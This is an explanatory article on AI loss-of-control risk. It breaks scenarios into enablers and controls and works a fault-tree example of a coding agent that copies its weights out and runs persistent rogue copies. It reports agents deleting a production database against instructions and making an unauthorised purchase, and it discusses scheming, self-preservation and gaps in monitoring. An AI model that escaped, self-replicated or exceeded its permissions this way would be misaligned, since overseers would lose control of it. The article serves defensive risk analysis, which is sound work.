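# Breaking AI Loss-of-Control Risk into Enablers That Can Be Controlled

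## What loss of control means and what makes it possible

In the study of AI risk, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, limit, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. Most of the worry concerns agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools and take many actions towards a goal without a person prompting each one. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot still decides what happens next, but an agent may take ten more actions after a bad one before anyone looks.

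Every such scenario has preconditions. An agent cannot run a copy of itself on a rented server unless it has a connection to the server, an account with the hosting company and a way to pay. Removing any one of these prevents that scenario. Each precondition is therefore a place to intervene, and people who disagree about whether AI systems will ever try to escape can still agree about who should hold the hosting account. A precondition of this kind is called an enabler, which is any ability, resource or right of access that an AI system must have or obtain for a given scenario to happen. A control is a technical or organisational measure that removes, limits or monitors an enabler.

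The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, names three broad preconditions for loss of control: an AI system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the access and opportunity. If a scenario needs enablers A, B and C together, its probability is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). Because no factor is larger than 1 and any of the three enablers can go first, the scenario can be no more likely than its least likely enabler. For example, if an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever getting money, a scenario that needs money has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, however capable the agent is. This limit applies only to that scenario. An agent that finds one route closed may reach the same outcome by another, which is called substitution.

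### Two official definitions

How much has to go wrong before control counts as lost? Two documents that went through long rounds of consultation give different answers.

One is the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary and its safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. The chapter names four risks, including loss of control, which it defines as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition applies whether or not they could regain that ability. Elsewhere, the chapter lists difficulty of reversal among six characteristics that may contribute to a risk being systemic, but none of the six is essential.

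*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) sets the EU wording beside a definition from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that depends on whether control can be recovered. In that definition, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that phrase. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is a little more exact: regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible".

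Some real incidents count as loss of control under one definition but not another. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a study for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe two examples. A coding agent deleted an entire production database although its instructions forbade any change. OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without asking for consent when the user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Both incidents fit a literal reading of the EU definition, because people failed to direct the system reliably. But control was not hard to regain in either case, so neither would count under a definition based on how hard recovery is.

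In the database incident, the agent needed permission to delete and the freedom to act without a person confirming. It did not need money, a second machine or a copy of its model weights (the file of learned numbers needed to run an AI model). Under the EU definition, then, permissions and unattended operation matter most, and whoever set the agent up can change both. If loss of control begins only where recovery becomes very costly, the system has to keep running while people try to stop it. Computers beyond the operator's reach, passwords that still work after the operator has cancelled the old ones, and a source of funds then become relevant.

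This second list can also include things much larger in scale than a coding agent's delete rights. Writing only about catastrophic cases in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) names five things that an out-of-control system would depend on at global scale: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Where recovery would be extremely costly, Gruetzemacher advises preparing ways to cut these off. Where recovery would be impossible, no response plan would help, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand, such as hardware that lets an autonomous system act only with cryptographic authorisation. The hope is that this would make recovery possible, though still costly.

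Stix and colleagues think the literal reading of the EU definition is too broad, and one of their two arguments is good. The *Code of Practice* reserves the term systemic risk for risks with a "significant impact on the Union market", and one mistaken online purchase has no such impact. Their other argument, that no concrete scenario in the research literature is that small, is weaker. People write scenarios about catastrophes because catastrophes worry them, so a survey of those scenarios was unlikely to include an incident as small as a wiped database.

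Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make a more basic criticism, that the literature discusses loss of control at length without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that view, people lose control when they can no longer get what they need, such as a reliable supply of food, even if no AI system gains control. Disruption is enough, and systems far below superintelligence can cause it. A search for enablers can easily miss such cases. It works best for active loss of control, in which an AI system's own behaviour undermines human control. In passive loss of control, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, people stop exercising meaningful oversight for various reasons, which can happen without anyone giving an AI system access credentials.

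The EU's early trigger is the more useful of the two for finding enablers, because most chances to remove an enabler are gone by the time recovery has become very difficult. But the trigger needs to exclude trivial errors, so the working definition requires serious harm that people can no longer prevent in time.

### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues prefer to grade the cases by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started, which covers both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting the process it has already set off.

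| Degree | Events it covers | Where the line runs | Plotted scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in losses | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between the other two | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

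The 12 plotted scenarios came from a review of 130 works. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, but only 12 had outcomes concrete enough to put a price on. The researchers found existing estimates of the economic damage for six of these and made their own rough calculations for the other six. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics and a large war.

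The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counts a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it costs $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The same assessment uses a $100 million threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Using that threshold would have made the boundary more than ten times lower. None of the 12 scenarios would have changed category, since the least costly comes to $30 billion, but a real incident might be classified differently.

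The scale is logarithmic. A scenario's score is 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so $550 trillion scores 100, the $1.4 billion line falls at 62, and the least costly scenario scores about 71. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes because the scenarios in the literature seldom give enough detail to estimate persistence separately. Every point therefore sits on the diagonal, and the chart cannot show a grave event that people stop quickly or a minor one that nobody can stop. This limits its use for finding enablers, since a small agent that nobody manages to switch off is a case worth plotting.

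The researchers drew their boundaries by judgement and say that none is exact. Others divide the range differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses numbered levels, with Level 5 for a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms in which corrective measures no longer work. Stix and colleagues don't count Deviation as loss of control proper, but they allow that some of these small failures may be early warnings of larger ones. A list of enablers probably helps most during an incident of the middle degree, because people can still regain control and the difficulty of doing so depends on what the system can still use.

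### An agent that may not publish

Suppose a bakery sets up an agent to manage its social media page. The agent can write a decent post, and it can access the site and read its content. Its account lets it save drafts, but only the owner may publish.

Writing the post is a capability, something an AI system can do when well prompted and fully equipped. The connection to the site is an affordance, an available resource or opportunity to affect the world. The right to read and draft is a permission, an authorisation to use an affordance in a particular way. Stix and colleagues use nearly the same example and point out that permission to publish is useless to an agent that cannot reach the site.

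Propensity is what the system tends to do under real conditions. Suppose the bakery's offer ends at midnight and the owner has gone to bed. One model might leave the draft where it is, while another that writes equally well might look for some other way to publish the post.

The last factor is the deployment context, meaning what an AI system is used for and the environment in which it is used. The same agent with the same rights would pose a more serious risk at a public health agency during an epidemic. The use matters as well as the environment. Stix and colleagues consider a military AI system high-stakes when it is part of a targeting system, but not when it transliterates archive documents.

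Separating capabilities, propensities, and affordances and permissions is useful because evaluators assess them differently. Laboratory tests estimate capability. Propensity is harder to measure because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, a model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave differently in each. Evaluators can identify affordances and permissions mostly by inspecting how the system is set up. The *Code of Practice* also lists them separately, with 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources of risk. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities would suffice for loss of control, or at what level, so Stix and colleagues base their framework on deployment context, affordances and permissions.

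Some limits on an agent's permissions are technically enforced, while others are only written in its instructions. If the social media site refuses to publish anything from the agent's account, the limit holds whatever the agent tends to do. If the owner has merely typed "do not publish" into the instructions, the limit depends on the agent's propensity to follow instructions. OpenAI's Operator bought something without asking for consent, even though it had been trained to ask before buying anything.

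### Five enablers, granted or obtained

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeatedly gives the same examples of access and permissions that bear on loss of control: internet connectivity, cloud computing, running code, opening accounts and making payments. These five enablers are resources or rights rather than skills or inclinations.

| Enabler | What it gives an agent | How an operator might grant it | How a system might obtain it |
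|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | A way to reach other systems | Connect it to the internet | Ask a person to open a connection |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys or tokens that prove a right of access | Issue it an account | Come across a key in a file it can read |
| Autonomous execution | Freedom to run code and carry on unattended | Stop requiring approval for each step | Start a process that outlives the session |
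| Compute | Processors and memory to run on | Assign it servers | Open a cloud account |
| Money | A means of paying for the rest | Give it a budget or a payment card | Earn it, or persuade someone to send it |

Somebody administers each of the five, so they are promising places for controls. But what an operator grants and what a system obtains for itself need different controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both by describing settings where AI systems "have or can gain" the access needed to cause harm. Stix and colleagues likewise count access that a system acquires either through people or independently.

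An operator can list what it has granted an AI system and take it back. The usual rule for granting access is least privilege, the security principle that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. But the operator's list doesn't include what the system obtains for itself, and the person best placed to stop that often works elsewhere, such as at a bank or at the cloud company that checks a new customer's identity.

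The two also overlap. Stix and colleagues point out that an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Its operator has in effect granted it compute and further credentials without deciding to. Similarly, an agent with permission to run arbitrary code can do things on the machine that its overseer never learns about. A complete inventory therefore has to include whatever an agent could gain by using the access it already has.

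How much that is depends on the agent's capabilities, so the inventory goes out of date. Withholding a password, for example, is less effective against an agent that is good at hacking. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that models still did not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. By August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* called for continuous monitoring of systems with advanced offensive cyber capabilities, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example, in case they come to power fully autonomous cyber agents.

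A system may not always need to obtain the enablers itself. People might deliberately release a highly agentic system, which the *Singapore Consensus* counts as a separate route to loss of control. They might also instruct one to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think less human control would be good. Such an operator can grant all five enablers from the first day. Only outsiders, such as the companies that supply the network connection, the servers and the payment account, could then withdraw one.

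## Ways of breaking a scenario into parts

Suppose a software company uses a coding agent to fix bugs. The agent works on its own machine inside the company's network, where it can edit code, run commands and download software from the internet. The model runs on the company's servers, so its weights are files on the same network. The agent's machine also holds a key to the company's cloud account, because some fixes need testing on rented servers. One weekend, while nobody is watching, the agent sets up copies of itself on computers the company neither owns nor rents. On Monday an engineer switches off the agent's machine, but the copies keep running.

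This is autonomous replication, which means an AI system sets up and sustains working copies of itself without human help. It is also a rogue deployment, because the copies run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. An analyst could break the scenario down by what surrounds the agent, by the abilities it needs, by stages in time, or by means, motive and opportunity. The choice affects where the company looks for something to fix.

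### What surrounds the agent

Stix and colleagues' DAP framework divides an AI system's surroundings into deployment context, affordances and permissions, with a set of questions for each.

For the deployment context, Stix and colleagues ask whether the environment and the use together are high-stakes. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects, and if complexity and lack of time would let it spread before anyone could react. Their initial list contains critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. The coding agent's context is fairly ordinary at a hotel-booking company, but at an AI developer the same agent may be editing the code that trains the next model. They also ask whether a failure could cascade into connected systems. A company can investigate this through threat modelling (working out in advance how things could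 go wrong) and red teaming (having people attack the system to find its weak points). In a few contexts, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, they would reject deployment whatever the benefits and safeguards.

For each affordance, they ask whether the task needs it. If it does, they ask what actions it would make possible, including harmful ones, and how far permissions could narrow them. For each permission, they ask what the minimum is and whether its benefits justify the loss of human oversight. For both, they also want the operator to consider whether a more advanced system could manipulate a poorly informed user into granting more. The coding agent needs to run commands, but it may not need the open internet, since the company could keep approved software packages on an internal server. It needs the cloud key only while it is testing.

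An agent can take an action only if it has the capability, an affordance brings the action within reach, and no enforced permission rules it out. If C, A and P are the sets of actions that meet each of these conditions, the agent can take only the actions in all three sets, C ∩ A ∩ P. Removing an action from either A or P is therefore enough to stop it, so a company that cannot withdraw an affordance can often narrow a permission instead.

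In an appendix, Stix and colleagues work through the example of an agent that summarises and answers a user's email. They assume the inbox is not high-stakes, then go through what the agent would get.

| Proposed access | Concern | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | The task does not need it | Leave it out |
| Deleting emails | The user could not recover them | Let the agent archive them instead |
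| The user's files | The agent could attach a confidential file to an email | Limit it to a folder that only the user fills, require approval before sending, or have the user attach files |
| Reading emails | The agent could pass on what it read to other people | Show it only the current conversation |
| Reading the calendar | The agent could reveal private appointments | Show it only which times are free |
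| Downloading attachments | An attachment could contain malware | Forbid downloads, or allow only small files of safer types |

The confidential file illustrates the overlap. To leak it, the agent must both read it and send it, so the user can prevent the leak by limiting which files the agent can read or by approving each email. Removing internet access achieves less than the table suggests, because the agent can still email anyone in the world, and a recipient may act on the message. Operators therefore have to look at what each affordance lets the agent affect, whatever it is called. As Stix and colleagues acknowledge, the example also leaves out attackers who hijack the agent by hiding instructions in an email. This is a large omission for a system meant to read messages from strangers.

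The checklist that goes with the example adds two useful questions. The first is whether an affordance or permission would turn an ordinary context into a high-stakes one. Giving the hotel company's coding agent access to customers' payment records might do this. The second is whether the company should reject the deployment because the remaining risks outweigh the benefits. Stix and colleagues want operators to repeat the exercise at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one.

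### The abilities it needs

A scenario can also be broken down by what the model can do. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) drew eight properties from published accounts of how loss of control might happen: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. They focus on capabilities, but several of these properties are at least partly propensities. For example, they define self-preservation as attempting to resist being shut down. They concede that capabilities and propensities are sometimes hard to separate.

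Uuk and colleagues divide autonomous replication into exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside server, and adaptation, in which it gets itself working in the new environment. Both have to succeed in the coding-agent scenario, because the copied weights do nothing until something runs them.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) goes into more detail. Its tests cover finding the agent's files, retrieving the weights, copying files between machines, deploying the model locally and remotely, and running commands. The success rates on these sub-tasks are then inputs to a single estimate of the ability to self-replicate. (RepliBench is another test suite built from parts of this kind.)

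Averaging a model's success rates across steps can hide whether it can complete all of them. Suppose replication takes five steps and a model succeeds at each 80% of the time. If the steps are independent and the model gets one try, it completes the chain with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A second model that always succeeds at four steps and never at the fifth also averages 80%, but it cannot replicate unless it finds a way around the fifth step. The breakdown is most useful for finding such a step, because a company would like to know which single improvement would complete the chain.

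Evidence on whether models can carry out autonomous replication as a whole is limited. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies and found only two that addressed it. One weakly supported the claim that models can do it, and the other weakly opposed it. They rated autonomous replication "speculative", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. Their evidence comes from systems available up to mid-2025, so it may understate what newer models can do.

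### Stages in time

Security analysts usually want to know what an intruder does next, and many use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the non-profit MITRE. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) explains the catalogue's three levels: tactics are the attacker's purposes, techniques are the ways of achieving them, and procedures are specific implementations. Getting hold of credentials would be a tactic, searching files for keys would be a technique, and the exact commands the coding agent ran that Saturday would be a procedure.

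One approach divides the scenario into a sequence of stages: the agent looks around its machine, uses a credential, copies the weights out, starts them elsewhere and arranges for the copies to keep running. For each stage, a defender can ask what traces it would leave and how long there would be to respond. A company that notices the weights leaving on Saturday morning is in a far better position than one that discovers the copies on Monday.

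The catalogue does not fit AI agents perfectly, because MITRE built it from intrusions carried out by people. An outside attacker has to break in first, but the company gave the coding agent an account. Defences at the edge of the network may therefore detect nothing unusual until the weights leave. *Signals in the Noise* recommends keeping the catalogue's structure and filling it with techniques specific to AI. It expresses more doubt about the Cyber Kill Chain, which lists the stages of an attack in order from reconnaissance to the attacker's objective, because an autonomous system may not follow that order. For example, the coding agent might start a copy of itself before looking for anything else, or several copies might work on different stages at once.

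*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) adapts the method to personal AI agents, which act on a user's own machine. Five of the six stages in its attack sequence are tactics from ATT&CK. The other, context manipulation, is new because ATT&CK has no equivalent for an attack on a language model's reasoning. In such an attack, the agent's own reasoning triggers the harmful action, so the attacker need not inject any code. The analysis is about outsiders who exploit an agent, whereas the coding agent may have had no outside help. The company would still need to check for an outsider, since the later stages could look the same either way.

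### Means, motive and opportunity

An analyst can ask whether an AI agent has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm, as a detective would ask about a suspect. In a scenario where the agent copies itself, the means are the abilities it needs to replicate, the motive is whatever would lead it to make the copies, and the opportunity could be a weekend when it has a cloud key and nobody is monitoring it.

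Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) assumes three conditions that closely match these, then maps the routes by which an AI system could escape human control. The first is that an AI company has deployed the system to do AI research, which gives it the opportunity. The second is that the system is highly capable, which gives it the means. The third is that it is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from its developer's, and tends to scheme, meaning it takes covert actions to pursue those goals. This is a reasonable way to explore one serious threat, but a company should not assume that every incident requires all three conditions.

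An agent can cause this scenario without wanting to escape. Suppose somebody tells the coding agent to keep a test service available whatever happens, and the agent concludes that the safest course is to run spare copies of itself in several places. Its only motive is to do the job. Stix and colleagues allow for such cases with the term "catalyst", which covers both misalignment and a "pure malfunction" that involves no misalignment. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause loss of control once a catalyst occurs. Means and opportunity are then already in place, and only the absence of a catalyst prevents loss of control.

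Including motive is still useful because it separates a deliberate escape, where the agent may try to hide what it is doing, from an accident that leaves plain traces in the logs. An engineer who suspects a deliberate escape should trust the agent's own account of what happened much less.

### What each breakdown leaves out

| Breakdown | Parts of the coding-agent scenario | What it makes visible | What it hides |
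|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | The job, the network connection, the cloud key, the right to act unattended | Access that the company can list and withdraw | How much the model can do with the access that remains |
| Abilities | Finding and copying the weights, setting up a server, getting a copy to run | Which step the model still fails at | Whether this agent ever gets the chance |
| Stages in time | Searching, using a credential, copying, starting up, staying up | When the company could notice and interrupt | Routes that skip or reorder stages, and decisions made long before the first one |
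| Means, motive and opportunity | Ability to replicate, a reason to, an unwatched weekend | The difference between a deliberate escape and an accident | Harm without a motive, if the analyst treats motive as essential |

All four methods work best on an event with a beginning, such as the agent's first copy. Barrett and colleagues also describe accumulative loss of control, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until a trigger sets off the loss of control. For example, the company might have added the cloud key in March, stopped reviewing weekend work in May and moved the weights to a more convenient server in June. Each change could have passed its own review. An analyst who starts with the agent's actions on Saturday will probably miss this history. Hazard analysis of the whole system, including its people and procedures, is better suited to finding it.

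The company can combine the breakdowns and would learn something from each. But it has limited time, and people disagree about whether it should start with what the model can do or what the model can access.

### Starting from capabilities or from access

Stix and colleagues accept that a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's short summary of their study, describes a capabilities-first approach as "not yet sufficiently mature" for systematic governance.

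Experts disagree about which capabilities matter. The EU *Code of Practice* and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* both list deception, autonomous replication, AI research and situational awareness (a system's understanding of itself and its circumstances). But the report adds persuasion and offensive cyber skills, among others, while the code includes items better described as behaviours, such as resistance to having goals modified.

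Researchers also disagree about what each capability consists of. For example, they dispute whether an AI must be able to self-replicate to pose the dangers usually grouped under autonomous replication and adaptation. A single agent that moved to an outside server and stayed there might be just as hard to switch off as ten copies. The categories keep changing too. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind grouped deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, with other risks of deception and persuasion. A year later, they treated it as a separate area with its own subcategories.

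Even an agreed capability would need a threshold beyond which it becomes dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 policy set its first threshold for AI research at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework instead based its threshold on whether a model had been used to speed up AI development substantially compared with historical rates. Neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control.

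Their last objection is that a model moderately good at both hacking and persuasion might be dangerous even though it stays below the threshold for each. Uuk and colleagues, who do study capabilities, support this objection. They decline to merge their eight ratings into one estimate for loss of control because there is no validated model of how the properties combine.

These objections are good reasons not to wait for a complete theory of capabilities, but some of them also apply to access. Nobody has a validated model of how a network connection, a cloud key and a weekend without monitoring combine. The DAP framework does better on thresholds because least privilege limits an agent's access to what its task requires. The company knows the task, so it doesn't have to work out how much access would be dangerous. If the coding agent's task doesn't require the open internet, the company can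 remove that access without first agreeing on what the model can do.

Access that the task does require is harder to deal with. Permission to run commands is nearly harmless if a model can only start the company's tests, but it may open most of the company's computers to a model that can find and exploit a flaw in the network. People who use capability thresholds therefore reply that a list of access rights means little without knowing what the system can do with them. Uuk and colleagues similarly argue that whether safety measures in general are sufficient depends on the capability of the system they constrain, and that researchers dispute whether any would be sufficient for a highly capable one.

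Capability tests can also justify a deployment that access limits alone could not. An AI developer can argue that a model cannot carry out a threat because it cannot perform the actions the threat requires. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, a blog post by miclchen, calls this an inability argument and describes it as the simplest type of safety argument. It cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. If the coding agent cannot get a copy of itself running on an unfamiliar server, the company has some protection even if it forgot about the cloud key. But the argument no longer holds once a model learns the missing step, and by then the company may have grown used to giving broad access.

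The set notation from earlier shows why both sides are needed. Reducing affordances and permissions shrinks A and P, which leaves the agent fewer possible actions whatever C contains. This works as long as C stays separate from A and P, but a sufficiently capable agent can enlarge A and P itself. Stix and colleagues expect this to become a problem. They warn that future systems may persuade or compel people to grant access, or may get around the limits in unforeseeable ways. They also expect economic and strategic pressure to give agents more access as they become more useful.

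In practice, Stix and colleagues also consider capabilities. In their checklist, they ask what undesirable behaviours an affordance or permission would unlock "given the AI system capabilities", and whether the system can manipulate users into granting more. An operator cannot answer either question from a list of access rights. They call their approach complementary and claim only that it "largely" avoids the uncertainties about capabilities. Apollo Research also published work in 2025 on refining capability thresholds. The disagreement is mostly about what to do first while the science is unsettled.

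For the company with the coding agent, access is the better place to start. It can make the list this week, and removing access the task does not need is worthwhile under almost any view of the model's abilities. The company should then use capability tests to decide how much protection the remaining access needs and when to redo the list. A developer that publishes a model's weights has to start instead from what the model can do, because it cannot know what access thousands of future operators will grant, and it cannot withdraw that access later.

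## Choosing which parts to control

Once the company with the coding agent has listed what the agent can access, it has to decide what to deal with first. The list isn't enough to decide this, because it doesn't show which enablers the agent needs together and which can replace each other. Engineers in other industries record these relationships in a fault tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the first large-scale use of fault trees as the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure at a nuclear plant.

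The analyst starts with the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works down through its causes. Two kinds of gate join the causes. Under an AND gate every cause must occur, while under an OR gate any one is enough. For the company, the top event is that copies of the agent keep running on outside computers after an engineer has switched off the original machine. This requires three things:

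- W: the agent gets a copy of the model weights out of the network.
- Compute: the agent either buys it, which takes both funds (F) and an account with a hosting company (A), or hijacks somebody else's computer (H).
- P: the copies persist, meaning that they keep running once they have started.

In logical form, the top event is W AND ((F AND A) OR H) AND P.

### Cut sets and path sets

A minimal cut set is a group of events that is sufficient for the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. The coding-agent tree has two: {W, F, A, P} for buying compute and {W, H, P} for hijacking it. *Formal Dependability Modeling and Analysis* (2016), a survey of methods for checking whether systems are reliable, explains that analysts derive cut sets by Boolean algebra, which here means multiplying out the brackets. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023)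 says that small cut sets point to vulnerabilities because fewer things have to go wrong. The hijacking route needs three events, one fewer than the buying route.

A minimal path set is a smallest group of events whose prevention blocks the top event. *BFL* (2022), a paper on a formal logic for fault trees, precisely defines both minimal cut sets and minimal path sets. To block every route, a path set must contain at least one event from each cut set. The coding-agent tree has four minimal path sets: {W}, {P}, {F, H} and {A, H}. Blocking both F and A is not enough, because an agent that hijacks a computer needs neither money nor an account.

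The company doesn't need to estimate any probabilities to see that stopping the weights from leaving would block both routes, and that payment controls would need to be combined with measures against hijacking.

### The example in numbers

Probabilities help when the company can make an event less likely but cannot rule it out. Suppose the probabilities over a year are W = 0.1, F = 0.3, A = 0.2, H = 0.1 and P = 0.3. These numbers are invented, and we assume for now that the five events are independent.

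The chance that the agent can buy compute is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. For an OR gate, the analyst adds the two chances and subtracts the overlap to avoid double-counting cases where both routes work, which gives 0.06 + 0.1 − 0.006 = 0.154. The chance of the top event is then 0.1 × 0.154 × 0.3 = 0.0046, or a little under one in 200.

| Change | Chance of getting compute | Chance of the top event | Reduction |
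|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.154 | 0.0046 | – |
| Halve F | 0.127 | 0.0038 | 18% |
| Block F | 0.100 | 0.0030 | 35% |
| Halve W | 0.154 | 0.0023 | 50% |
| Block H | 0.060 | 0.0018 | 61% |
| Block F and H | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Block W | 0.154 | 0 | 100% |

Halving the chance that the weights get out reduces the risk more than cutting off the money completely. This comparison does not depend on W or P, because both multiply the whole result and cancel out. Cutting off the money would be better only if the chance that the agent can buy compute but not hijack it (0.054 here) were higher than the chance that it can hijack compute (0.1). So the company can rank these two measures without knowing how likely an escape is, as long as it can judge which source of compute is easier to get.

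The table assumes that blocking funds leaves H at 0.1. If the agent responded by trying harder to hijack a computer and H rose to 0.154, blocking funds would achieve nothing.

### What makes a good target

The most obvious quality of a good target is that it lies on every route, and only W and P do. Of the two, the company should prefer W, for reasons that are not in the tree.

One reason to control W rather than persistence (P) is that the company can enforce a limit on W outside the model, by storing the weights where no account on the agent's machine can read them. By the time P matters, the copies are on other people's computers, and the company has to ask the owners to switch them off.

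The company can also check the limit by having an engineer log in with the agent's credentials and try to open the file. Nobody can run a similar test for H, which depends on how well people around the world have secured their machines.

The last consideration is how much a control reduces the agent's usefulness. The agent can fix bugs just as well without access to the weights file, because it works by sending requests to the server that runs the model. Disconnecting the agent's machine from every network would also keep the weights from leaving, but the agent could no longer fetch the code it is supposed to fix. A control that makes the agent much less useful may not last, because people with deadlines will ask for exceptions.

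Controlling W does not always help. If the company uses a model whose weights anyone can download, W has probability 1, the top event becomes ten times as likely, and {W} can no longer serve as a path set. Protecting the weights also doesn't stop an agent from deleting the company's customer database, which is a separate scenario with its own tree. An enabler that appears in several trees, such as an overly powerful credential, may deserve attention before one that is decisive in a single tree.

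Another way to find the important steps is to estimate how much of an attacker's resources each one uses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who counted a step of a cyberattack as a bottleneck if it used at least 10% of the attack's total resources, then measured how much AI reduced the resources each bottleneck required. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because resources include time, money and knowledge, which are hard to put in one unit.

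### Removing, limiting and watching

Each type of control affects the tree differently. Removing the agent's access to the weights reduces W to zero, or close to it. Limiting makes an event less likely or slower. For example, a cap on how much data can leave the network each hour might make a copy take weeks instead of minutes.

Monitoring prevents harm only if it leads to a timely response. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of attempts to copy the weights out, and staff stop half of those in time. The control then stops 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of attempts, and W falls from 0.1 to 0.06. If nobody is on call at the weekend, the second factor is zero and a weekend copy goes ahead, however good the monitor is. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a shutdown order that comes too late as a hazard in its own right.

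An event tree suits this kind of control. It starts from an initiating event and branches on whether each safeguard works, so "the alarm sounded but nobody answered" gets its own branch. Combining controls can also help more than their separate effects suggest. The cap on outgoing data gives staff more time to answer the alarm, so they stop a larger share of attempts.

For each enabler, the first step is least privilege, which means removing any access the AI does not need. The company can then limit the remaining access and monitor whatever it cannot limit tightly. It should also monitor for use of access it thinks it has removed, because an alert would show that the access still exists.

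### When multiplication misleads

Suppose an escape takes three steps, and a model has a 0.1 chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Now suppose the model succeeds at all three steps if it has a certain skill and fails at all three if it doesn't, and there is a 0.1 chance that it has the skill. Each step still has a 0.1 chance of success, but the chance of completing all three is also 0.1, a hundred times higher than if the steps were independent.

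The connection matters even if it is imperfect. If a skilled model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and an unskilled one about 1% of the time, the overall chance of success at each step is again 0.1. The chance of succeeding at all three is about 0.073, still more than 70 times what it would be if the steps were independent.

In the coding-agent tree, skill at hacking could help with copying the weights, hijacking a computer and keeping the copies alive. With the same five probabilities, the top event's probability could be anywhere from zero to 0.1, depending on how the events are related. Safeguard failures can also share a cause. Three barriers that each fail 10% of the time provide little more protection than one if the same administrator password opens all of them.

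One standard remedy is to ask for conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the agent hijacks a computer given that it has got the weights out. The other is to add the shared cause to the model as a "common parent", calculate the result with and without that cause, and average the two results, weighted by how likely each case is. Murray and colleagues recommend using a common parent where analysts can identify the cause.

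Conditional estimates are hard to collect because experts may answer different questions. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) gave participants five scenarios in which AI persuasion threatens human control. Participants tended to focus on the barriers to carrying out the attack when giving lower estimates, but seemed to assume that the attacker had already overcome them when giving upper estimates. Averaging the two kinds of estimate would therefore not answer either question.

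Even correct conditional probabilities cover only the routes in the tree. The coding-agent tree has no branch for persuading a person to host the copy, for example, though the agent might do this. Analysts usually add a "leak" term for causes they have not modelled, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. If unmodelled routes had a 1% chance of success, that would exceed the 0.46% from the whole tree, and work on the known branches would leave most of the risk in place.

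More detail does not necessarily solve this. Murray and colleagues point out that experts find small steps easier to estimate, but that each split forces the analyst to choose some mechanisms and leave out others. A security expert estimating the overall chance of a break-in may allow for methods that no diagram lists.

### A working precedent in cybersecurity

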